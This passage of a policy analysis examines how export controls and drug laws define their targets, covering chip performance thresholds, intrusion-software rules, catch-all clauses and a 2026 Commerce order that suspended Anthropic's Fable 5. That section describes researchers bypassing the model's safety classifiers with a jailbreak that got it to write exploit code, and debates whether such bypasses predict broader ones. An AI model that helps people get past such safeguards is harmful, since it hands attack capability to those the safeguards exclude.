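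The market forecasts used to set limits could be wrong. The 190,000 limit rested on a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be common by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when auditors asked the ten manufacturers the administration had named, only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials said they hadn't formally studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally, so the main evidence for a higher limit came from the companies that wanted it.

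GAO's two reports seem somewhat inconsistent. If anyone could build a cluster, raising the limit on single machines would have done little harm, yet in 2002 GAO warned that the increase would give countries of concern computers they had trouble building themselves. Both points can be true if clusters were an imperfect substitute for single machines. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that a cluster didn't match a single powerful machine. The limit probably still slowed some buyers, but nobody in government had worked out how much.

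Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect common measure was better than none. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed on a replacement, which rates computers in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second, adjusted for the type of processor). The president adopted it in February 2006 with a new limit, but officials still didn't say which military uses they were trying to prevent. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) records that the president's report again failed to address all three requirements fully.

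### AI chip thresholds since 2022

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Entry 3A090 covered chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800. This score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

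The second condition dealt with clustering, since AI developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, but it was easy to avoid. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the same change to its more powerful H100 to create the H800.

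BIS revised the entry in October 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the bureau described the new rules as closing loopholes. The rules dropped the condition about links, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough. They also added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to stop buyers from assembling the same power from many small chips. Weaker chips could also need a license if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

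Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly missed both of the lower limits.

| Nvidia chip | Score (TPP) | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | covered | covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | not covered | covered |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | not covered | covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | not covered | not covered |

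Nvidia's H20 chip was slow at calculation but had very fast memory, which matters a great deal when a trained model writes long answers. Neither version of the rule measured memory speed. Even so, in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. A few months later, it said it would grant one.

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) does use memory speed, but to decide how license applications are reviewed. Chips above the old limits still need a license for China, but BIS will now consider applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so the new limit is just above an existing product, much as the limit of 28,000 MTOPS was just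 above the computers that officials expected to be on sale.

The rule also caps a chip's sales to China at half of its sales to American customers. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s under the cap, assuming that Nvidia had sold two million and that 85 percent of them went to American customers. A technical threshold for each chip can't limit the total computing power a country acquires. If that total is the concern, a million chips slightly below the threshold are worse than a few far above it.

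Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, because officials see a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

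The new threshold counts chips across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a unit. This addresses the criticism GAO made in 2000 of limits on single machines. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s at each of three unlinked sites and stay below the 12 million threshold at each. It would have trouble training one large model across those sites but could easily run finished models on them.

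A numerical entry depends on honest reporting, and the factory that makes a chip may not know how its designer will finish or sell it. BIS therefore has factories presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090 and are for data centers. The November rule gives some foreign designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Like the EU's presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the BIS presumption requires the people who have the technical information to prove that an exemption applies.

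### The entry for model weights

The Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last week in January 2025. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for chips and a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. Because BIS listed the weights as technology, a general-purpose model could be on the list in its own right, without proof that another listed item required it.

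The entry exempted published weights, and also closed models less powerful than the best published one. The second exemption dealt cleverly with drift, because the control would have narrowed automatically as downloadable models improved. But it wouldn't have helped with drift in the other direction. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the entry would have missed those models however capable they were.

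Exporters had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, according to GAO. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so nobody found out how the rule would have worked. Its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed 4E091 and most of the rest.

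The delay caused confusion even about rules the government wanted to keep. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved a 2023 license requirement for chips to another section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied, and Holland & Knight (2026) was still explaining in June 2026 that it did. An agency that wants to drop a threshold should amend the text promptly and restore whatever the threshold had replaced.

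### Defining intrusion software by what it does

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members tried defining spyware by what it does, because no measurement separates it from ordinary software. Companies in Europe were selling governments spyware that could take over a target's phone or computer, and several of those governments used it against journalists and dissidents. To count as "intrusion software", a program had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

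The members controlled the systems and software for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control the intrusion software itself, so a traveler with an infected laptop wouldn't need a license.

Security researchers recognized their own work in that description. To show that a flaw is real, they often write code that exploits it, and such code does much of what spyware does. Explaining the exploit to a software company in another country could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. A license can take weeks, but the company may need to fix the flaw within days. In 2015 HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the controls made it legally difficult to move research across borders.

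When BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the proposal. The United States then asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and included a further exception for most ordinary security work.

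The researchers' objection was sound, and the drafters could have anticipated it by asking a few researchers to apply the draft to a normal working week, which is essentially Diver's test. The members had to fix the problem by exempting activities, because attackers and defenders write the same code and a more exact description of it would not have helped.

### Numbers compared with functions

Numerical parameters gave exporters certainty about what was controlled. Nvidia's H20 fell 32 points below one limit, and the October 2023 entry clearly didn't cover it. But any published limit that helps exporters comply also helps them redesign their products to avoid the controls. Nvidia could design the H20 for the Chinese market because it knew exactly where the limits were.

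A regulator can choose a parameter that is hard to get around without giving up the capability being controlled. Nvidia met the earlier limits by slowing the links on the A100 and H100, which left their processing power intact. To meet the 2023 limits, it designed the H20, giving up about 85 percent of the H100's processing performance score. Much of what it removed was what BIS wanted to keep out of China. For an AI law, this favors thresholds based on the dangerous ability itself. A developer who gets below a compute threshold may still have a dangerous model, but getting below a threshold for helping with a nerve agent would mean removing that ability, as the law intended.

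Drift is harder to prevent, and regular revision only partly solves it. The computer limits changed seven times in less than a decade, but the changes followed the market, and GAO repeatedly found that nobody had linked the limits to a particular military danger. Anyone who raises a threshold because ordinary products have passed it should also have to say whether the original danger has gone away, since often the danger remains and the control has only become impractical.

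The function-based definition held up better in both respects. It had no numerical threshold to raise, and a spyware company that rewrote its whole product would still be selling something that evades detection and extracts data. But its first version covered too much legitimate work, and the United States went without the control for more than eight years while governments corrected the wording and turned it into national law, which was a serious drawback. This record suggests that numerical thresholds suit hardware, because its specifications are listed on a data sheet, and that function-based definitions suit software, provided that people who do similar work for legitimate reasons help write the exemptions.

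Even the intrusion software entry doesn't suit general-purpose AI well. It covers software "specially designed or modified" to create or deliver intrusion software, and a model that writes exploits because it is generally good at programming probably doesn't qualify. Replacing those words with "capable of" would cover the model, but it would also cover the models that security teams use to test their own systems. The exemptions for disclosure and incident response would help only partly, because they apply to what people do with an exploit, and a developer that exports a model can't know what its customers will do.

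## Adding a catch-all clause to a list

Officials who control dual-use goods have long added catch-all clauses to their lists to cover uses they can't predict. In June 2026 the US government used such a clause against a general-purpose AI model for the first time. Weapons treaties have relied on general clauses for much longer.

### Bans by purpose in the weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It contains no list of pathogens. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore store tonnes of chlorine, but a cylinder of chlorine dropped on a town is a chemical weapon. Lawyers call this purpose-based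 test the general purpose criterion, a name unrelated to general-purpose AI.

The wording about quantity makes purpose easier to judge. A hospital laboratory could plausibly be using a few milligrams of a toxin to study cancer, but not a hundred kilograms. Inspectors can't judge the purpose of an AI model this way, because one copy can serve both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner.

The chemical treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Governments use them to work out what they must declare, and inspectors use them to decide which plants to visit, but the schedules don't define what is banned. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, which face lighter checks.

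Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, but none was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules when the treaty came into force. In March 2018, attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Although the agent was not listed, the attack was illegal because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon.

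The treaty's members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. For the 23 years before that, the treaty's general clause banned making a Novichok as a weapon, but there was no routine checking. A laboratory that made a little for permitted research didn't have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

Two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The treaty's inspection body found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the updated schedules. The general clause again covered it.

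The biological treaty has a general clause and no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after joining it. A list of pathogens alone wouldn't have exposed that program. But a ban by purpose is hard to police without an agreed set of things to declare and count, which the chemical schedules provide.

### What an exporter has to know

Export law uses the same division, though here the list itself creates legal duties. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) distinguishes list-based controls from controls on end users, end uses and services. End-user controls apply to named buyers, such as the foreign companies and institutions on the US government's Entity List. End-use controls cover unlisted items when they are intended for a certain purpose.

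Suppose an American company wants to sell a foreign customer a program that simulates hot gases. The program isn't on the Commerce Control List and the customer isn't on the Entity List, but the company must still ask what the program is for. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research center, American rules since the early 1990s have required a license for any item, however ordinary, if the exporter has "knowledge" that it will help make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.

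"Knowledge" here includes awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable. An exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing if the item does go to such a use. Officials also expect exporters to look into "red flags", meaning anything odd about a sale. If the customer turns out to be a bakery, for example, the company has to resolve its suspicions before delivering the software.

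A separate clause covers military intelligence. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, an exporter needs a license for any item subject to the rules if it knows the item is for military-intelligence use in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other places. The Commerce Department later used this clause against Anthropic.

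Controls on services go further still, because they apply to what Americans do rather than to the item. CSET points out that an American who helps someone develop a biological weapon with an AI model breaks the law even if the model is foreign or free to download. The export lists mostly exempt published software, so controls on services cover a case that the lists can't.

All of these clauses work best when the provider can identify the customer and what the customer plans to do. A company that serves a chatbot to millions of people rarely can. If a missile laboratory opened an account in its own name, the provider would have a clear duty to act, but a laboratory trying to avoid detection would use another name. A provider that scans conversations for misuse might learn enough to have "knowledge". The rule on deliberate ignorance makes it less tempting to stop scanning to avoid that knowledge.

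### How a government informs one company

Governments can tell an exporter about risks it doesn't know of. BIS can inform a company that a particular transaction carries an unacceptable risk, and the company then needs a license even if it would not otherwise have needed one. Exporters call the notice an "is informed" letter, although CSET notes that BIS can also inform people orally.

BIS can also inform everyone at once by changing the regulations. It did so in October 2022, using a clause written for weapons programs to restrict a whole industry. It told all Americans that supporting the production of advanced chips in China "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction and therefore needed a license. Allen and Goldston call that judgment novel.

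The government doesn't publish the letters it sends to single companies, so outsiders can't count them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes Commerce as using them "fairly regularly" for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step toward a public rule. A legislature that wants to know whether an agency uses such a power routinely or only in emergencies should require it to report the number of letters each year.

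The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) has a catch-all clause in Article 4 and another in Article 5 for surveillance technology that buyers might use for repression or serious human rights violations.

| | United States | European Union (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses covered | weapons of mass destruction, missiles, military intelligence in certain countries | weapons of mass destruction, missiles, military uses in countries under an arms embargo |
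| If the exporter knows of such a use | it needs a license | it must notify its national authority, which decides |
| If the exporter only suspects one | it must resolve the suspicion first | depends on the member state |
| Who can inform an exporter | the Commerce Department | the member state's authority |

The European version relies less on the exporter's judgment, because a company that knows of a problem gets a decision from an official. It also makes more work for officials, and the 27 national authorities may disagree about the same product. An EU government worried about hacking would probably have trouble using Article 4, since a cyberattack doesn't fit easily under any of the uses it covers. Article 9 would suit that government better, because it lets member states control unlisted items for public security reasons.

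The EU's definition of an export includes making software available electronically to people outside the Union. This seems closer to covering a hosted chatbot than anything in the American rules, but a person who only receives the chatbot's answers hasn't received the software.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released its newest model in two versions on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. The government helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

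Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Commerce gave the company 90 minutes.

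Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, though the order was about foreigners.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section. The other is the military intelligence clause, which lets BIS notify a company of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military's intelligence users.

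Press reports disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. A Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he gave no basis for them, while Reuters says he cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts fit a letter that named a risk but offered no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick didn't identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

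### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He described the order as a reluctant last resort.

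In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws. The government itself had given the company only verbal evidence, and Anthropic believed the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

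Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same task to eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. On that evidence, this jailbreak provided almost no uplift, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models.

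The tests don't fully resolve the government's worry. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with classifiers meant to block dangerous requests, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A way past the classifiers might matter more for what it could later unlock than for what it unlocked first. Anthropic replies that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique got into that margin without reaching the dangerous abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, but Anthropic had said that someone probably would eventually.

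So the real disagreement was over whether a small bypass predicts a large one. Anthropic published test results on the narrower question of what this bypass had yielded. The government published no results on either question, although Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads BIS, later told Congress that the decision rested on its own evaluation of the risks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position.

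### Whether answering a question counts as an export

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Users sent text and received text back, but never received the model weights. The order was lawful only if that exchange was an export or, for foreigners inside the United States, a "deemed export". The deemed export rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country.

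BIS had long taken a different view of online software. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. The House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly provide that power.

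Commerce could argue that access to a model is equivalent to having a copy, because users can distill the model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories query its models in bulk to do this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering finished software. Programmers can, with much work, turn such software back into something like source code, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover it. The comparison is good legally but less convincing on security, since distillation seems to work fairly well.

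Another theory treats each answer a model gives as the export, so instructions for building a listed hacking tool might count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the government's legal basis plausible partly for this reason. But Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole and named no listed item that their answers would help anyone build.

The order's geographic scope is harder to defend. The military intelligence clause concerns a particular group of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including people with no obvious connection to the stated risk, such as a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

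The old entry for model weights, which BIS had stopped enforcing in 2025, wouldn't have solved the problem either. A control on weights applies to people who handle them, who in this case were mostly Anthropic's staff. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could have kept some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak from accessing the weights.

Drafters should define the regulated act separately from the regulated item. If a legislature wants to control access to hosted models, it should write "provide access to" in the statute. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, doubts that a system built for controlling things can govern capabilities at all. That may be too pessimistic, since the House managed to draft a bill about remote access, but the system does need language that covers new kinds of acts.

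### How the restrictions ended

In another letter on June 26, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, and reserved the right to change the names at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of approved institutions at more than 100. The catch-all had become an enumerated list of permitted users. The less restricted model returned first, for defenders the government trusted, while the public version remained unavailable.

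Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted more innocent programming work. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing.

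Ten days before the shutdown, Executive Order 14409 had invited companies to make similar promises voluntarily. Kessler told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's pathway, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. A catch-all power can therefore change how companies behave even when the government isn't using it.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a start-up with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model and its answers were informational materials, which US sanctions law shields from control. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case once access returned. The government lifted the restriction but kept the legal theory behind it,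 so it could still send the same letter to another developer.

### Speed and the missing safeguards

The order took effect within hours, but the EU needed about eleven months after the Grok scandal to ban AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, and adding the Novichok entries took more than two years. If Fable 5 really had been giving foreign intelligence services a new weapon, no amendment to a list would have arrived in time.

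Commerce got that speed by skipping steps. Kessler told the committee that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the State, Defense and Energy department review that license applications receive. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the emerging technology law requires, and if not, what allowed it to bypass it.

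Skipping steps is easier to accept when a mistake can be undone. A hosted model can come back in a day, so wrongly suspending one means customers lose some weeks of service, while wrongly leaving a dangerous one online could do far more harm. This only justifies a short suspension, however. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and set no deadline for the government to prove its case. A statute could let an official act at once but end the order automatically after, say, 21 days unless other agencies confirmed it and the company had seen the evidence. The June order would have fit within that limit.

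### Who the order reached and who it missed

The restriction was much broader than the stated danger. Officials feared certain foreign intelligence services, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic chose to shut down completely, which affected every customer, but it had little choice because it faced penalties and could not check users' nationality. Anyone drafting a rule that depends on who the user is should first find out whether the provider can determine that.

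The order was also too narrow. Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit demonstration and remained available to anyone. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, writes that weak controls let adversaries obtain the technology, while strict ones push customers toward foreign substitutes, as happened before with satellites and night vision equipment. He sees faster innovation as the only good solution. As a narrower remedy, drafters could require officials to consider, before they act, whether the same ability is already on the market. SB 53 disregards what other foundation models reveal, but an emergency order could treat the availability of similar models as evidence without making it a complete defense.

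### Notice and equal treatment

An "is informed" letter gives notice only to the company that receives it. Anthropic knew exactly which models and people the order covered, but its customers learned of it when the service stopped, and the public couldn't read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. Other developers couldn't tell which ability had triggered the order or how much of that ability was too much. The four members of Congress asked for those criteria and for the conditions under which the government would restore access.

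The same secrecy makes it impossible to judge whether Commerce treated Anthropic fairly. There was reason to suspect it had not, because the company was already in court with the administration over the military's use of its models, the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order, and, according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the order had added politics to an ordinary software problem.

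There may also have been reasons to treat Anthropic differently. Its underlying model was the most capable at hacking, and if Sacks's account is right, the company had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. OpenAI agreed to a limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later and received no such order. But even a justified order looks like a punishment when outsiders can't check whether it was based on capability, cooperation or a grudge. A published criterion would have let them check.

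The Bureau of Industry and Security has since shown, with its November 2026 rule on renting out chips, that it can write an end-use control in public. The rule uses the same "knowledge" test as the older catch-alls. It applies to every exporter, exempts commercial recommendation systems such as those used by online shops, and gives data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the limit 90 days to obtain a license. It took effect immediately, but anyone can comment on it for 60 days. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers changes of use after the original sale, so a data center that later starts serving a Chinese customer needs a license at that point.

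Mayer Brown suggests a similar route for models. BIS's control list has a holding category, 0Y521, for sensitive items that don't yet have a regular entry. Once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a temporary entry there that applies to every developer. These entries lapse after a year unless BIS renews them or gives the item a permanent entry. An emergency letter could cover the first few weeks, followed by the temporary entry for the months officials need to write a permanent one.

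## Checking a draft for evasion

Once officials publish an entry that applies to every developer, each developer's lawyers can look for a way around it. McBarnet and Whelan, in their 1991 article *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, called this "creative compliance", using the wording of a law to escape its purpose without breaking it. British companies at the time had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their accounts, and the law defined a subsidiary mainly by shareholding and control of the board. Some companies therefore legally hid debt from investors by borrowing through firms they controlled in practice but which fell just outside the definition.

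One objection is that clear lines are meant to allow some avoidance. In England, shops larger than 280 square meters can open for only six hours on a Sunday, and nobody accuses a grocer of cheating for building a shop of 270. Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, defended holding decision-makers to the language of a rule. If officials could punish people for staying just outside that language, people could no longer tell from the rule where they were safe.

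The two cases differ in what the avoidance changed. The grocer's shop really is smaller, while the hidden debts were as large as before. A drafter should therefore look for changes that are cheap and leave the danger the same:

1. Split the provision into its elements, including the exemptions and the definition of who must obey.
2. For each element, find the cheapest change that would take a company outside it.
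3. Ask whether the danger would remain after that change.
4. Compare the cost of the change with the cost of obeying.
5. If the danger would remain and the change is cheaper, rewrite the element or openly accept the gap.

Suppose a draft says that a company selling a chatbot "intended to give medical advice" must test it for dangerous errors. The company could avoid the rule by giving the chatbot away and earning money from advertising, or by writing "for information only" under every answer. Either change would be easy, and patients would still get the same bad advice. Removing the chatbot's medical ability would also take it outside the rule, but would remove the danger too. A better draft would cover anyone who makes available a chatbot that people are likely to use for medical advice. That wording would cover many more chatbots, so its coverage would need a separate check.

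For a new AI law, the answers to steps 3 and 4 are mostly guesses. Drug law has some data, because sellers have long responded to lists of banned substances by selling slightly altered versions.

### Banning fentanyl's variants as a class

Fentanyl is a powerful opioid that doctors use for severe pain. Illegal sellers began offering variants of it in the United States in 2013. The Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned 17 of them, one by one, between 2015 and the start of February 2018, according to its *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Each temporary ban typically took over a year, agency officials said in GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), and more variants appeared in the meantime. Sellers could easily escape the element "is one of these named substances" while still selling a dangerous drug.

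On February 6, 2018, the DEA banned a class of "fentanyl-related substances", defined by their structural resemblance to fentanyl. The class contains thousands of possible compounds, many of which may never have been made. Westlake (2025), an emergency physician who calls himself the policy's primary architect, told Congress that he wanted to stop people from creating new variants. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the attorney general may publish a list of known members of the class, but an unlisted substance is still illegal if it fits the definition.

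| | Before the class ban | After it |
|---|---|---|
| New variants identified | 26 (January 2016 to January 2018) | 12 (February 2018 to July 2020) |
| Law enforcement reports of variants not banned by name | 7,058 (2016 and 2017) | 787 (2018 and 2019) |

Part of the drop in reports comes from how officials counted. The DEA had banned 11 variants by name shortly before the class ban, so the later figure leaves out 5,065 reports about those 11. Including them raises the later figure to 5,852, which makes the fall about 17 percent instead of 89 percent. The number of new variants is better evidence, because banning old variants by name doesn't directly reduce it. New variants went from about one a month to one every two and a half months. The later ones were also rarer. One variant from the earlier period appeared in 2,149 reports in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total for all 12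 later variants.

GAO didn't determine what caused either fall. China, a major source of these drugs, banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in May 2019, and prices, laboratory testing and police priorities may also have changed. Sellers may have returned to ordinary fentanyl. Deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018, while deaths involving its variants fell. Reports of all fentanyl variants and related compounds, including those banned by name, rose from 28,464 in 2016 and 2017 to 43,967 in 2018 and 2019. The class ban probably made inventing variants less worthwhile, but these figures don't show that it made the drug supply safer.

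Sellers can also switch to drugs outside the banned class. Colombo Plan's *Emergence of orphine class of synthetic opioids* links China's 2019 ban to the appearance later that year of nitazenes, a different family of opioids. When China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, another family, the orphines, followed. UNODC (2026), the United Nations drugs office, also reports more orphine detections after that ban. But UNODC's *Opioids>>Emerging threats* says most orphines arrived in 2024 and one in 2019, so the 2025 ban can't have created them, though it may have increased demand. Green (2026), in *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses*, describes David Zhu's research, which finds the same pattern across several recent drugs.

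Banning the class made evasion harder but still possible, because a seller now needed a new family of drugs rather than a new variant. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2019 bill would have defined a banned class by how opioids act on the body, which would presumably have covered the newer families too.

### Harmless and useful compounds in the class

A structural definition also covers compounds that do no harm. Throckmorton (2021), in *The Overdose Crisis*, told Congress that the Food and Drug Administration had data on the effects and harms of fewer than 30 fentanyl-related substances. Some tested substances lacked the expected opioid effect, so the agency couldn't make a finding about the whole class. He added that small changes to an opioid can produce a medicine that blocks opioids, such as naloxone, which reverses overdoses.

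Throckmorton still supported the class ban, but with a fast procedure for removing substances from it. If health officials found that a substance had little potential for abuse, the Justice Department would have 90 days to take it off the schedules, the legal lists of controlled drugs. Congress left this procedure out of the 2025 law, so a harmless compound has to go through the ordinary one, which requires much more evidence.

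Researchers may have trouble producing that evidence, because the class is in Schedule I, the most restrictive list. By the time of GAO's report, the DEA had approved all 28 scientists who applied to study the class. But officials and research groups said that getting every approval for Schedule I research could take more than a year. The 2025 law simplified some of those steps. *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits* proposes placing newly controlled substances in a less restrictive schedule at first. An AI law that covers a class of models because they resemble a dangerous one should likewise give a developer a quick way to show that its model is harmless.

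### The UK's ban by effect

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines its target by effect. It bans making, supplying, importing or exporting any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect" in a person who consumes it, meaning that it affects their mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition covers coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food, medicines and drugs that the older Misuse of Drugs Act already controls. A seller can't escape the definition by slightly altering a drug, because the new version would still be covered unless it lost the effect that customers want.

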